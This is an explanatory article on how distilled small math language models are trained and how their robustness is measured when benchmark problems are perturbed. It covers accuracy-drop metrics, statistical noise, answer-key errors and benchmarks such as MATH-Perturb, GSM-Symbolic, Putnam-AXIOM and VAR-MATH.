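# Brittleness of distilled math models when problems are changed

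## Distilled math models and the ways a problem can be changed

A distilled math model is a small language model trained to solve math problems by imitating a stronger model's written solutions. Researchers call the small model the student and the stronger one the teacher. The step-by-step text a model writes before its final answer is its reasoning trace. Many groups took up the approach after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released six such students. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company reported that the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), solved 28.9% of the problems in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model from May 2024.

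A model can reach a high score on such a test in several ways. It may have seen the problems before, since old contest problems circulate online with worked solutions, or it may recall techniques that recur in the hundreds of thousands of traces used to train a distilled model. Researchers therefore test models on perturbations, which are deliberate changes to a problem made to see whether a model that solved the original still succeeds. Two claims recur in this work. The first is that small distilled models lose more accuracy under perturbation than frontier models, the strongest models available at the time of a given study. The second is that distilled models fail because they recall solution patterns instead of reasoning.

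### How a student learns from reasoning traces

In *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) described the procedure for the OpenThinker family of student models, whose separate steps they had tested in more than 1,000 controlled experiments. For mathematics, they chose a single source of machine-written problems and kept the questions that drew the longest responses from a language model, presumably because harder questions take longer to answer. The teacher then answered each question sixteen times. The finished set holds 850,000 mathematics examples, plus 350,000 from programming and science. With sixteen answers per question, the mathematics part covers only about 53,000 different questions.

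Many developers filter the traces next. DeepSeek sampled several responses to each prompt, kept the correct ones, and removed traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs. About 395,000 mathematics traces remained, averaging about 6,100 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Guha and colleagues tried similar checks and found no gain. A student trained on randomly selected traces averaged 64.8% on three mathematics tests, compared with 61.4% for one trained only on traces that a GPT model had verified. They skipped the filter for their final model, OpenThinker3, so it very probably learned from some traces with wrong answers.

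In training, the student receives the problem and the opening of the teacher's trace, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the parameters so that the token the teacher actually wrote becomes more probable, and it does this at every position in the trace. For a problem x and a trace of tokens y₁ to y_T, it minimises

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), summed over t = 1 to T.

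This is the cross-entropy loss, which Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) also used to fine-tune GPT-3 models on school math problems in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. The loss weights every token equally, whether it belongs to a stock phrase, a multiplication or the one remark that justifies the method, and no term in it depends on whether the method suits the problem.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts. To train R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, DeepSeek had the model write sixteen solutions to each question and used a program to compare the final answers with the known ones. Leaving aside a second reward for correct formatting, an attempt gets a reward r of 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The program converts this into an advantage, A = (r − mean) / standard deviation, using the mean and standard deviation of the sixteen rewards. If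 four attempts are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the right attempts more probable and the wrong ones less probable. If all sixteen attempts are right, or all are wrong, they provide no training signal because their rewards are identical.

In this way, a model can find methods that no teacher showed it. But the reward depends only on the final answer, and Cobbe and colleagues pointed out that some solutions reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning. Filtering traces by their final answers has the same weakness.

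The contrast is one reason to suspect that distilled models are brittle. In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the *Nature* version of its paper, DeepSeek warns that narrow or biased data in supervised fine-tuning can impair a model's ability to generalise to new contexts. On unaltered problems, however, distillation worked better for small models than reinforcement learning did. A 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps scored 47.0% on the 2024 invitational examination, while a student of the same size, fine-tuned only on R1's traces, scored 72.6%. These scores don't show how the two models would compare on edited problems.

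Many small models combine the two methods. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), from NVIDIA, describes a model trained with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, and Guha and colleagues list another NVIDIA model, Nemotron-Nano-8B, under both headings. The second stage can matter a good deal. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA researchers reported that a 1.5-billion-parameter model given prolonged reinforcement learning scored an average of 15.7% higher on mathematics tests than DeepSeek's student of the same size. When a model with both kinds of training fails on an edited problem, distillation may not be the cause.

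### The models and the tests

Three families of students learned by fine-tuning alone. DeepSeek built the six DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, released in January 2025 with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, by fine-tuning open models from Alibaba (Qwen) and Meta (Llama) on about 800,000 samples. OpenThinker, by Guha and colleagues, uses public data. The teacher for its third version was QwQ-32B, an Alibaba model that scores below DeepSeek-R1 on several tests but produced better students. NVIDIA released OpenReasoning-Nemotron, a family of four Qwen-based students, in July 2025. According to NVIDIA's *OpenReasoning Nemotron 7B*, they learned from five million responses by DeepSeek-R1-0528, a later version of R1.

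Their members with 7 billion parameters all descend from the same generation of Qwen models, but their scores lie far apart:

| Student | Teacher | Training examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | about 800,000 | 51.3% | 38.0% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | QwQ-32B | 1.2 million | 69.0% | 53.3% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 5 million | 84.7% | 78.2% |

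Guha and colleagues measured the first two rows and NVIDIA the last, so differences in test settings account for part of the spread. DeepSeek reported 55.5% for its student model on AIME 2024, four points above the figure in the table. Even so, two distilled models of the same size differ by 40 points on AIME 2025, which is a reason not to treat small distilled models as one group.

The problems come from five main sources. GSM8K, by Cobbe and colleagues, is a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. MATH, from *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), contains 12,500 high-school competition problems in seven subjects, rated from 1 to 5 for difficulty. The American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) are contests for school pupils, and some MATH problems come from them. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination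 (AIME) is the harder round for pupils who do well in the AMC, and researchers usually test models on one year's 30 problems. The William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition is a contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada.

### One problem and its variants

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) edited 279 of the hardest problems in MATH for *MATH-Perturb*. One of these problems is simple enough to use as an example for every kind of change. Ten people sit at a round table, a random draw picks three of them as presenters, and the solver must work out how likely it is that their seats were consecutive. There are 120 ways to choose three people from ten. Ten of these are consecutive, one for each possible middle person, so the probability is 10/120, or 1/12.

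The mildest edit changes a number. With twelve people there are 220 possible trios, of which twelve are favourable, so the answer is 12/220, or 3/55. A symbolic template replaces the number with a variable. For n people the probability is 6/((n − 1)(n − 2)), and a program can use this formula to generate any number of versions, each with a known answer. The template's writer still has to limit the values of n. At n = 3 the formula gives an impossible probability of 3, because it counts the only trio three times, once for each possible middle person.

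A rewording changes the text of a problem but keeps the mathematics. For example, ten diners sit at a circular table, three are chosen at random to speak, and the solver must find the probability that those three are in consecutive seats. A distractor is added text that does not affect the answer, such as a remark that four of the ten diners are wearing hats. The answer remains 1/12 in both cases.

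Huang and colleagues edited the problem differently. In their version, the three people present in a specific order, and the question asks for the probability that the second presenter sits next to both the first and the third. The second presenter must therefore have the middle of three consecutive seats. There are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ordered choices of three presenters. Any of the ten people can be in the middle, and their two neighbours can speak first and third in two ways, so 20 choices qualify and the answer is 20/720, or 1/36. This is a hard variant, a lightly edited problem that the original method no longer solves. How far an edit must go to count as hard is a matter of judgement, because a solver who already has the original answer of 1/12 can multiply it by 1/3, the chance that the middle person of a consecutive trio presents second.

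The original problem and the ordered version for ten people come from the benchmark, and the other versions are illustrations. The table adds a version that combines a new number with a set order. It also lists the answers a model would give if it repeated the old result or reapplied the old method.

| Version | Correct answer | Old result repeated | Old method reapplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
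| Twelve people | 3/55 | 1/12 | 3/55 |
| Reworded | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| Remark about hats | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| Set order, ten people | 1/36 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| Set order, twelve people | 1/55 | 1/12 | 3/55 |

### Competing explanations of a failure

A model that solves the original problem but fails on one of these versions may have remembered the answer or solution to that particular problem, which is called answer recall. Changing a number is the natural test, since a model that relies on answer recall will give 1/12 for a table of twelve. The reworded version and the remark about hats cannot detect answer recall directly, because the remembered answer is still correct there. They may reveal it indirectly if the new text is too different from the original to trigger the memory, but that failure looks the same as a failure to understand the sentence.

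Huang and colleagues checked for recitation on their hard variants by counting how often a wrong answer matched the correct answer to the original problem. For fifteen of their eighteen models, such matches made up less than 10% of errors. They read the matching responses and found only one in which a model had in effect reproduced its response to the original. Straightforward recitation therefore explains few of the errors in that experiment. However, none of the eighteen models came from the three families in the table of students, so the finding may not apply to those families.

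Method recall is applying a remembered technique without checking that it fits the problem. Changing only the numbers does not expose it, because a model that has memorised "pick the middle person, add the neighbours" will still get the correct 3/55 for twelve people and look robust. Only a hard variant makes the technique fail. But if that variant keeps ten people, the old result and the old method both give 1/12, so a grader who sees only the final answer cannot tell which the model used. Changing both the number of people and the order makes the two answers differ, as the last row of the table shows.

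Even then, an answer of 3/55 does not prove that the model remembered the original problem, because a model or person who had never seen it could give the same answer by overlooking the words about order. The reasoning trace can help rule out such a misreading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic frontier model of 2024, restated the conditions of the ordered problem correctly, so it had not missed the words, but it then concluded that all three people must sit consecutively and answered 1/12. Huang and colleagues classed the error as memorisation, though it could equally be an error of logic, since sitting consecutively is necessary for the ordered condition but not sufficient. The model failed in half of their twenty runs of the problem, and they attributed 30% of those failures to replacing the ordered condition with the consecutive one, so most of the failures on their own showcase example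 had some other cause.

If a model has misread a problem, clearer wording should also help. If it fails on the ordered problem but succeeds when the text states that the second presenter must sit between the other two, the original wording probably caused the failure, although the clearer text also reveals part of the solution. A misreading is easier to spot with a distractor, because the number of hats appears in the calculation.

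An execution error is a slip in carrying out a sound method. Cobbe and colleagues found arithmetic slips so common in the models of 2021 that they gave the models a calculator. Such slips are especially easy to mistake for a failure of method when a problem's numbers are changed, because a problem about a table of 117 people needs the same idea as one about a table of ten but much more awkward arithmetic. One remedy is to accept an unevaluated expression as the answer. Another is to sample many attempts, since slips tend to produce different wrong answers, while a recalled answer or method keeps producing the same one.

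The remaining possibility is that the edited problem is simply harder. Huang and colleagues asked their annotators for hard variants that require deeper understanding, and they attribute the lower scores partly to greater difficulty. Their error analysis covered only problems where a model had solved the original or a mild edit. This rules out a general inability with the topic, but the variant may still be harder. A better control would be an unfamiliar problem with the same mathematics. For example, if three of ten lamps in a ring light up at random, one after another, what is the probability that the first and second are neighbours, and the second and third as well? The answer is again 1/36. If a model regularly solves the lamp problem but fails the table problem, the difficulty of the mathematics cannot be the reason, and it becomes more likely that the familiar problem is interfering.

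## How a drop in accuracy is measured

Testing the claim that small models collapse under perturbation means comparing drops in accuracy between models that usually start from very different scores on the original problems, so the choice of measure can decide which model lost more. In tests by Huang and colleagues, OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from September 2024, scored 94.27% on the 279 original problems and 78.49% on the hard variants. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned math model from Alibaba released the same month, went from 58.78% to 27.24%. The Qwen model does not belong to any of the three student families, so the pair illustrates only the arithmetic.

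### Absolute, relative and log-odds drops

Let a be a model's accuracy on the original problems and b its accuracy on the variants, both as fractions. The absolute drop is a − b, expressed in percentage points, and the relative drop is (a − b)/a. A third measure uses odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. An accuracy of a gives odds of a/(1 − a), and the natural logarithm of the odds is the log-odds.

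| Measure | Formula | o1-mini | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop | a − b | 15.8 points | 31.5 points |
| Relative drop | (a − b)/a | 17% | 54% |
| Change in log-odds | ln[a/(1 − a)] − ln[b/(1 − b)] | 1.51 | 1.34 |

The Qwen model lost twice as many points as o1-mini and three times as large a share of its score, but o1-mini had the larger change in log-odds because it made very few mistakes on the original problems. It got 263 right and 16 wrong on the originals, odds of about 16.4 to 1, and 219 right and 60 wrong on the variants, odds of about 3.7 to 1. Its odds fell by a factor of 4.5, while the Qwen model's fell from 1.43 to 0.37, a factor of 3.8. The same drop in points changes log-odds more near 0% or 100% than near 50%. A fall from 95% to 85% changes them by 1.21, while a fall from 55% to 45% changes them by only 0.40.

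Two models are equally robust by absolute drop if they lose the same number of points, but a weak model may not have that many points to lose. MAmmoTH2-8B, another model in the same experiment, solved only 12.9% of the originals, so it could not have lost 15.8 points, as o1-mini did. The relative drop instead compares the share of solvable problems that each model loses when the problems are edited. By this measure, a Qwen model as robust as o1-mini would have scored 48.9% on the variants.

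The change in log-odds assumes that an edit makes a problem harder by the same amount for everyone, and that the chance of success depends on the gap between ability and difficulty:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

A Qwen model with the same shift as o1-mini would have scored 24.0%, slightly below its actual 27.2%. Assuming equal shifts makes sense if the hard variants are simply harder, because extra difficulty lowers a mid-range model's score by many more points than that of a model near 100%, even if neither is brittle. The relative drop makes sense if a model recalls some fixed share of its solutions and loses them when the problem changes. Neither measure is correct in general, and reporting only one means choosing between these hypotheses before looking at the data.

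The reversal does not show that o1-mini is the more brittle model. If the four scores are treated as independent samples, the gap of 0.17 between the two log-odds changes has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of about 0.35, so the two models are indistinguishable on this measure. The gap of 15.8 points between their absolute drops has a standard error of about 4.9, so it is very unlikely to be chance. It is therefore safe to say that the small model lost more points than the other, but whether it is less robust depends on the assumption.

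### Loose and strict scores

Symbolic templates add another choice, since a model may solve some versions of a problem and fail others. Yao, Cheng and Tan (2025), in *VAR-MATH*, made up to five versions of each contest problem and reported two scores. The loose score is the average accuracy over all versions. The strict score gives credit for a problem only if the model answers every version correctly. If pₖ is the model's chance of solving version k of a problem that has K versions, the problem contributes

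loose = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_K) / K

strict = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_K,

and the test score is the average of these values over all problems. To estimate them, Yao and colleagues asked each version several times, drew one stored answer per version at random, noted whether all of them were right, and repeated the draw many times. With enough draws, the result settles at the formulas above, with each pₖ replaced by the share of stored answers that were right.

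The strict score falls whenever a model is unreliable, whatever the cause. Suppose a model solves a third of the problems 90% of the time, another third 30% of the time, and the rest never, and that the numbers in the problem make no difference to it at all. Its loose score is (0.9 + 0.3 + 0)/3, or 40%. Its strict score over five versions is (0.9⁵ + 0.3⁵ + 0)/3, or about 20%. Half of its score has disappeared although it is completely indifferent to the edit. Other models with the same loose score, and the same indifference, would get very different strict scores:

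| How the model reaches 40% | Loose score | Strict score, five versions |
|---|---|---|
| Solves 40% of the problems every time, the rest never | 40% | 40% |
| Solves a third 90% of the time, a third 30%, a third never | 40% | 20% |
| Solves every problem 40% of the time | 40% | 1% |

Real results can look much like the middle row. Light-R1-7B-DS, which its developers made by further training DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student, scored 40.8% on AIME 2024. On Yao and colleagues' versions, its loose score was 40.6%, so changing the numbers barely lowered its average accuracy, but its strict score was only 23.8%.

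The bias makes small models look worse because they tend to be less consistent. A stronger model that solves 90% of the problems 98% of the time, and never solves the rest, would have a loose score of 88% and a strict score of 81%. That is a relative drop of 8%, compared with 51% for the small model in the middle row. A reader who saw only those two drops would conclude that the small model depends on familiar numbers, but in this example neither model does.

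Applying the strict rule to five repeats of the original problem would separate the two effects. Yao and colleagues instead compare the strict score on the variants with the ordinary average on the originals, so their headline drops combine sensitivity to numbers with inconsistency across repeated attempts. The control needs little extra computation when researchers have already sampled each original many times. If c of n stored answers to a problem are right, the share of five-answer sets with no mistake is C(c, 5)/C(n, 5), where C(n, 5) is the number of ways to choose five items from n. For 14 right answers out of 16, this gives 2,002/4,368, or 46%.

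If the strict score on the variants is clearly lower than this control, the model's accuracy depends on the numbers in the problem. For example, a model might solve a problem every time with four sets of numbers and half the time with a fifth. Its loose score, the average over the five sets, is 90%, and its strict score, the chance of solving all five, is 50%. A model that solved the problem 90% of the time whatever the numbers would have the same loose score but a strict score of 59%. The real effect of the numbers is this nine-point difference, which without the control would be hidden in the 40-point gap between the first model's loose and strict scores.

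The same problem affects studies that never use a strict score. Researchers often look only at problems where the model solved the original, and count how many of the edited versions it fails. In the middle row of the table, the problems that the model solves on one attempt are mostly, but not only, the ones it can solve reliably. If it attempts those problems again without any edits, it will solve only 75% of them. Huang and colleagues chose the cases for their error analysis partly in this way, and luck can affect which cases are chosen. o1-mini solved one of their hard variants in 15 of 20 attempts, so a single attempt would have put that problem among the failures one time in four.

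Researchers in neighbouring areas already use such controls. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test, in which the method compares two samples of answers from the same model. Any difference between them is noise and provides a baseline for judging differences between conditions.

### Chance errors on small tests

On an invitational examination with 30 problems, one extra right answer raises the score by 3.3 points. The standard error for one run at accuracy p on n problems is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 40% on 30 problems, this is 8.9 points, which gives a 95% range of about 17 points either way. Comparing one run on the originals with one run on a separate set of 30 variants raises the standard error of the drop to 12.6 points, so a measured fall from 40% to 30% could easily occur by chance even if changing the problems had no effect.

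*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates this error into two sources. Prediction noise arises because the model may answer the same question differently on another attempt. Data noise comes from the choice of questions, since another year's examination might have been easier for the model. For the model that solves a third of the problems 90% of the time, a third 30% of the time and a third never, prediction noise on 30 problems is 5.8 points and data noise is 6.8 points. Their variances add, so the total error is √(5.8² + 6.8²), the same 8.9 points as before. Averaging ten runs of the test reduces prediction noise to 1.8 points but does not change data noise.

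In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured how much distilled models' scores vary between runs. They ran each test with several random seeds, the starting values that determine which token a model picks when more than one is likely. Over ten seeds on AIME 2024, DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student averaged 28.7% with a standard deviation of 4.8 points, and its 7-billion-parameter student averaged 52.3% with a standard deviation of 6.3. On MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH, the standard deviation over three seeds was only 0.3 points for both. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds for tests as small as AIME. When they repeated the tests this way, several published improvements on the 1.5-billion-parameter student were no longer significant, and a published drop from a single run may also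 be noise.

Comparing each variant with its own original cancels most of the data noise. A hard original usually has a hard variant, so the difficulty lowers both scores and has little effect on the difference. For example, if the same model has ten runs on 30 originals and ten on 30 variants, and the edit has no effect, the standard error of the drop is 10.0 points when the variants come from unrelated problems but 2.6 points when each is paired with its original. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for such paired comparisons and advises reporting the differences question by question. Pairing doesn't remove the variation that arises when an edit hurts some problems more than others.

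Generating more versions from the same templates reduces the standard error less than it seems to. Thirty templates with fifty versions each yield 1,500 answers. A naive calculation, which treats these answers as independent, gives a standard error of 1.3 points for the same model. The correct figure is 6.9, because versions of the same template share a difficulty. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such calculations, standard errors that account for repeated sampling of the same item can be more than three times the naive ones. The usual remedy is to resample whole problems, with all their versions, when estimating the error.

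A dispute over GSM-Symbolic shows what these corrections can do. Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple created that benchmark in 2024 from 100 GSM8K problems, with fifty new versions of each, and reported that accuracy fell across 25 models. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* reports that, for 21 of the 25, the difference was not statistically significant when each model was tested separately. That analysis had only the overall scores to work with and could not pair questions. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran 20 of the models again and fitted

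log-odds of a correct answer = β₀ + β₁ × variant + u,

where "variant" is 0 for an original and 1 for a new version, and u is a separate adjustment for each template's difficulty. The coefficient β₁ then measures the effect of the change. It differed significantly from zero for eight of the 20 models, before any correction for running twenty tests. All 20 have fewer than 30 billion parameters, and none was a frontier model in 2026.

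A drop that is not statistically significant does not prove that a model is robust. With 100 original problems and an accuracy of 80%, the original score alone has a standard error of four percentage points, and an unpaired test would usually miss a true drop of five. Small drops across many unrelated models can also add up to evidence of a decline, even when no single drop is convincing. The blog post checked for this using two sets of seven models, with one model from each family in each set, and found weak evidence of a general decline.

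Log-odds computed from average scores can understate the drop on individual problems, which the separate adjustment for each template also corrects. For example, a model might solve a third of the problems 90% of the time, a third 30% of the time, and a third never. If an edit lowers the log-odds by 1 on every problem the model can solve, its average score falls from 40% to 30%, a drop of only 0.44 in log-odds. The figures of 1.51 for o1-mini and 1.34 for the Qwen model come from averages, so they depend on how each model's successes were spread over the problems.

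### Wrong answers with other causes

Developers set a token limit on each response, and a model that reaches the limit may stop before it states an answer. A grading program usually counts such a response as wrong. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that lower limits reduced the scores of DeepSeek's distilled models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on all three tests. They allowed most models 32,768 tokens, but only 4,096 for those built on Qwen's math models with a short context. Even at the higher limit, responses that came close to it were almost always wrong.

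Truncation can be mistaken for brittleness, because an edited problem may need a longer solution than the original. If a student model hits the output limit on 2% of the originals and 12% of the variants, truncation may account for up to ten points of its drop in accuracy. Raising the limit and seeing whether the drop shrinks is a better check than leaving out unfinished responses, which would make the remaining score too high because they tend to come from the hardest problems. Even among finished responses, longer ones were more often wrong, so some of the extra errors on long problems will remain at any limit.

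Refusals and empty responses should also be counted separately. A model may decline to answer, sometimes correctly, because an edited problem is ambiguous or contradictory. The test format can also be the cause. When Długosz and colleagues changed the style of the worked examples in their prompts, Meta's Llama-3-8B (April 2024) gave many empty answers and its accuracy fell sharply. They suggest that the model could not follow an unfamiliar format and solve the problem at the same time. If a response lacked the expected closing phrase, their grader used the last number in it. This common practice can hide such cases by recording an unfinished calculation as an ordinary wrong answer.

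Errors in the answer key are a particular risk for machine-made variants, because a program computes the answers from a formula written for the general case. The round-table formula from the previous section gives a probability of 3 for a table of three people, so a model that correctly answers 1 would get no credit. Under the strict rule, a model that is marked wrong on one version gets no credit for the whole problem. If 2% of the keys are wrong, a perfect model can score 98% on the loose measure but only about 90% on the strict measure over five versions.

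Wrong answer keys also distort the comparison between strong and weak models. Suppose 5% of the variants have wrong keys and the edit itself has no effect. A model with a true accuracy of 98% will appear to score 93.1%, a drop of 1.29 in log-odds. A model with a true accuracy of 40% will appear to score 38%, a drop of 0.08. On the log-odds scale, the stronger model would seem far more affected by the edit, even though the wrong keys caused both drops.

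Huang and colleagues had a second annotator check every answer, then reviewed every problem where o1-mini disagreed with the key. This is a sensible way to find mistakes, but it misses any wrong answer in the key that o1-mini also gave, so o1-mini would get credit for it and a model that solved the problem correctly would be marked wrong. Edits that add supposedly irrelevant remarks raise a related difficulty, because the remarks may matter after all. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a re-test with 2026 frontier models, found that the drop in accuracy from such remarks shrank drastically once doubtful items were removed.

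### A fair comparison between a small and a frontier model

The measures no longer conflict if both models have the same accuracy on the original problems. When two models each solve 60% of their originals, the one that scores lower on the variants has the larger absolute drop, relative drop and change in log-odds. Researchers can match the starting accuracies by giving the frontier model harder originals, but they then need evidence that the edits add similar difficulty to both sets. This evidence could come from unfamiliar problems with the same mathematics. If researchers instead give both models the same problems, they should report all three measures and claim that one model is more brittle only if the measures agree.

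The model should attempt each original and each variant at least ten times, under settings that suit it. Temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of tokens is, changed scores by up to 15 points in Hochlehnert and colleagues' experiments, so they recommend tuning it for each model and then keeping it fixed. The hardware should also stay the same. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student varied by up to 6 points on AIME 2024 across five computing clusters, so running the originals on one cluster and the variants on another could create a drop. For the same reason, it is better to rerun the originals than to rely on a published score.

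Comparing the two models requires testing the difference between their drops, using the standard error of that difference. A significant drop for the small model and a non-significant one for the frontier model do not establish that the drops differ. With 30 paired problems, ten attempts at each version, and both models as noisy as the example model, the standard error of the difference is about 3.7 points. The test could then reliably detect only a gap well above seven points, or an even larger one if the edit affects some problems much more than others. Any strict score should be reported for both models alongside the same score on repeated originals.

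A small distilled student and a frontier model differ in size, training data and often whether they were trained with reinforcement learning. A larger drop in the student's accuracy would therefore support the claim that small distilled models are more fragile, but it would not show that distillation is the cause. Testing that requires a third model with the same size and base model as the student, but trained without distillation.

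## Changed numbers and symbolic templates

A program can easily put new numbers into a problem, so many of the early perturbation studies used this method to test for answer recall. Few of them included a distilled model, so most of their results bear only indirectly on the two claims. VAR-MATH is the main exception. Its headline results show very large losses for small models, but its detailed results are much better for the distilled ones.

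### The first templates

In *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap*, Srivastava and colleagues (2024) rewrote 2,060 of the 5,000 test problems in MATH as short programs. Each program draws random inputs, writes the problem and computes the answer. One original problem asks for the probability that the two E's are not next to each other when the letters of SIXTEEN are shuffled. The program replaces the word with a random string of n letters that contains two E's. The E's have n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs of positions, of which n − 1 are adjacent, so the answer is 1 − 2/n, or 5/7 for SIXTEEN. GPT-4 solved the original but only one of three new versions.

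Srivastava and colleagues counted a problem as solved only if the model solved the original and all three versions. On this measure, models from 2023 and early 2024 lost between 58% and 80% of their accuracy. GPT-4 lost the least, falling from 1,299 solved problems to 541. But 239 of those 541 problems were the same in every version because they allowed no variation. Excluding them, GPT-4 fell from 1,060 solved problems to 302, a loss of 72%.

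Inconsistency explains little of this loss, because the loss was already close to its final size with a single new version. Difficulty may explain more. The prompts did not ask for written working, so most models had to calculate without intermediate steps, and some of the random numbers had ten or more digits. Srivastava and colleagues expected smaller losses with better prompts. At least one program is also faulty, because it can add extra labels to a spinner that the text still describes as having four sections. GPT-4 answered "no solution" to all three versions, as its instructions allowed when it did not know the answer. Srivastava and colleagues took this as a sign that its correct answer to the original was spurious, but a contradictory question would explain the reply equally well.

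*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) avoided several of these problems. It let the models write out their working, kept the new numbers close to the originals, and tested changes to names and numbers separately. When only the names changed, a model's score on the original problems was near the middle of its scores on the new versions. When the numbers changed, scores were lower on average and varied more. When both changed, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini fell from 88% to 82.1%, while GPT-4o went from 95% to 94.9%.

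Except for the two o1 models, every model chose its most probable next token, so asking the same question again would have produced the same answer. The variation between versions therefore comes from changes in the text, not from random sampling. The average drops are less certain. In the revised paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drops are not significant under their critics' assumptions, though they reject those assumptions. The results table also looks unreliable in places. Five base models have exactly the same score and spread on the new versions as their instruction-tuned counterparts, so the 25 models probably provide fewer than 25 independent results. For example, Llama3-8b and its tuned version both score 74.6% on the new versions, although they scored 61% and 74% on the originals.

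Another experiment added information needed to get the right answer. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour-long call costs $31. An added clause lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which brings the total to $24. A second clause then takes 25% off any bill above $10, which reduces the total to $18.

| Model | Originals | New names and numbers | One more clause | Two more clauses |
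|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 68.1% | 41.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 88.0% | 82.1% | 64.8% | 44.8% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 94.3% | 89.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% |

The small models lost far more than the large ones, but the longer problems also require more work. Gemma2-9b-it, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, lost 14% of its score with one added clause and a further 39% with the next. If each clause added the same chance of a mistake, accuracy would fall by the same proportion each time. Mirzadeh and colleagues see the accelerating decline as a sign of pattern matching, but they acknowledge that one clause can add several steps. The discount clause does, since the solver must compare the bill with $10 before reducing it. None of these models is a student trained on long reasoning traces,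 so the table supports a claim about small models but not about distilled ones.

### A distilled model on Putnam problems

In *Putnam-AXIOM*, Gulati, Miranda and colleagues (2025) tested a distilled model. They collected 522 Putnam competition problems and wrote programs to vary 100 of them. One problem is to count the points with whole-number coordinates from 0 to 2011 that cannot be the end of a certain kind of spiral. For an upper limit of N the answer is 5N − 2, so raising the limit from 2011 to 4680 changes the answer from 10,053 to 23,398. Only 37 of the 100 programs change a constant in this way. The other 63 rename the variables and leave the answer unchanged, so a model that recognised the problem could still get credit by repeating the old answer.

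DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, one of DeepSeek's six distilled models, had the steepest drop at 37.5%. GPT-4o lost 36%, and o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model from September 2024, lost 17%. These must be relative drops, since GPT-4o solved only 19% of the full set. GPT-4o lost almost as much as the distilled model, so the result is not evidence of a weakness specific to distillation. The ranking is also doubtful, because the abstract gives o1-preview a relative drop of 46.8%, which would be the largest of the three. That figure is a 19.6-point fall divided by the model's 41.9% accuracy on all 522 problems, although only 100 of them have variants.

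Gulati and colleagues also simulated contamination by fine-tuning a model until it had largely memorised the original problems. Its accuracy rose from 23% to 80% on the originals and from 12% to 33% on the variants. This case is a useful reference because the cause of the gap is known. The absolute drop grew from 11 points to 47, and the change in log-odds grew from 0.78 to 2.09, but the relative drop rose only from 48% to 59%. Reporting only the relative drop, as many studies do, would have shown little difference between the model before and after it memorised the test.

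### How VAR-MATH builds a template

Yao and colleagues applied the template method to the 2023 AMC and the 2024 and 2025 AIME. For each problem they worked out how the answer depends on the given numbers, replaced some of the numbers with variables, chose a range of values that keeps the problem valid, and derived a formula for the answer by hand.

A geometry problem from AIME 2025 shows how much care this takes. Six points A, B, C, D, E and F lie on a line in that order, and G lies off the line. The problem gives seven lengths: AC = 26, BD = 22, CE = 31, DF = 33, AF = 73, CG = 40 and DG = 30. It asks for the area of triangle BGE. The solution has three steps:

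- AF is made up of AC, CD and DF, so CD = 73 − 26 − 33 = 14.
- Triangle CDG has sides of 14, 30 and 40, which puts G at a height of 24 above the line.
- BD and CE overlap in CD, so BE = 22 + 31 − 14 = 39, and the area is ½ × 39 × 24 = 468.

Yao and colleagues vary the lengths together, because changing one at random would usually give an awkward height or an impossible triangle. They set BC = x, AC = x + 18, BD = x + 14 and AF = x + 65, which keeps CD at 14 and the height at 24 and makes BE equal to x + 31. The area is then 12(x + 31) for any x from 4 to 12. The original problem has x = 8 and an area of 468, while x = 10 gives 492. A model that has memorized the answer 468 will fail when x changes, but one that has memorized the height of 24 can still reuse the hardest part of the solution.

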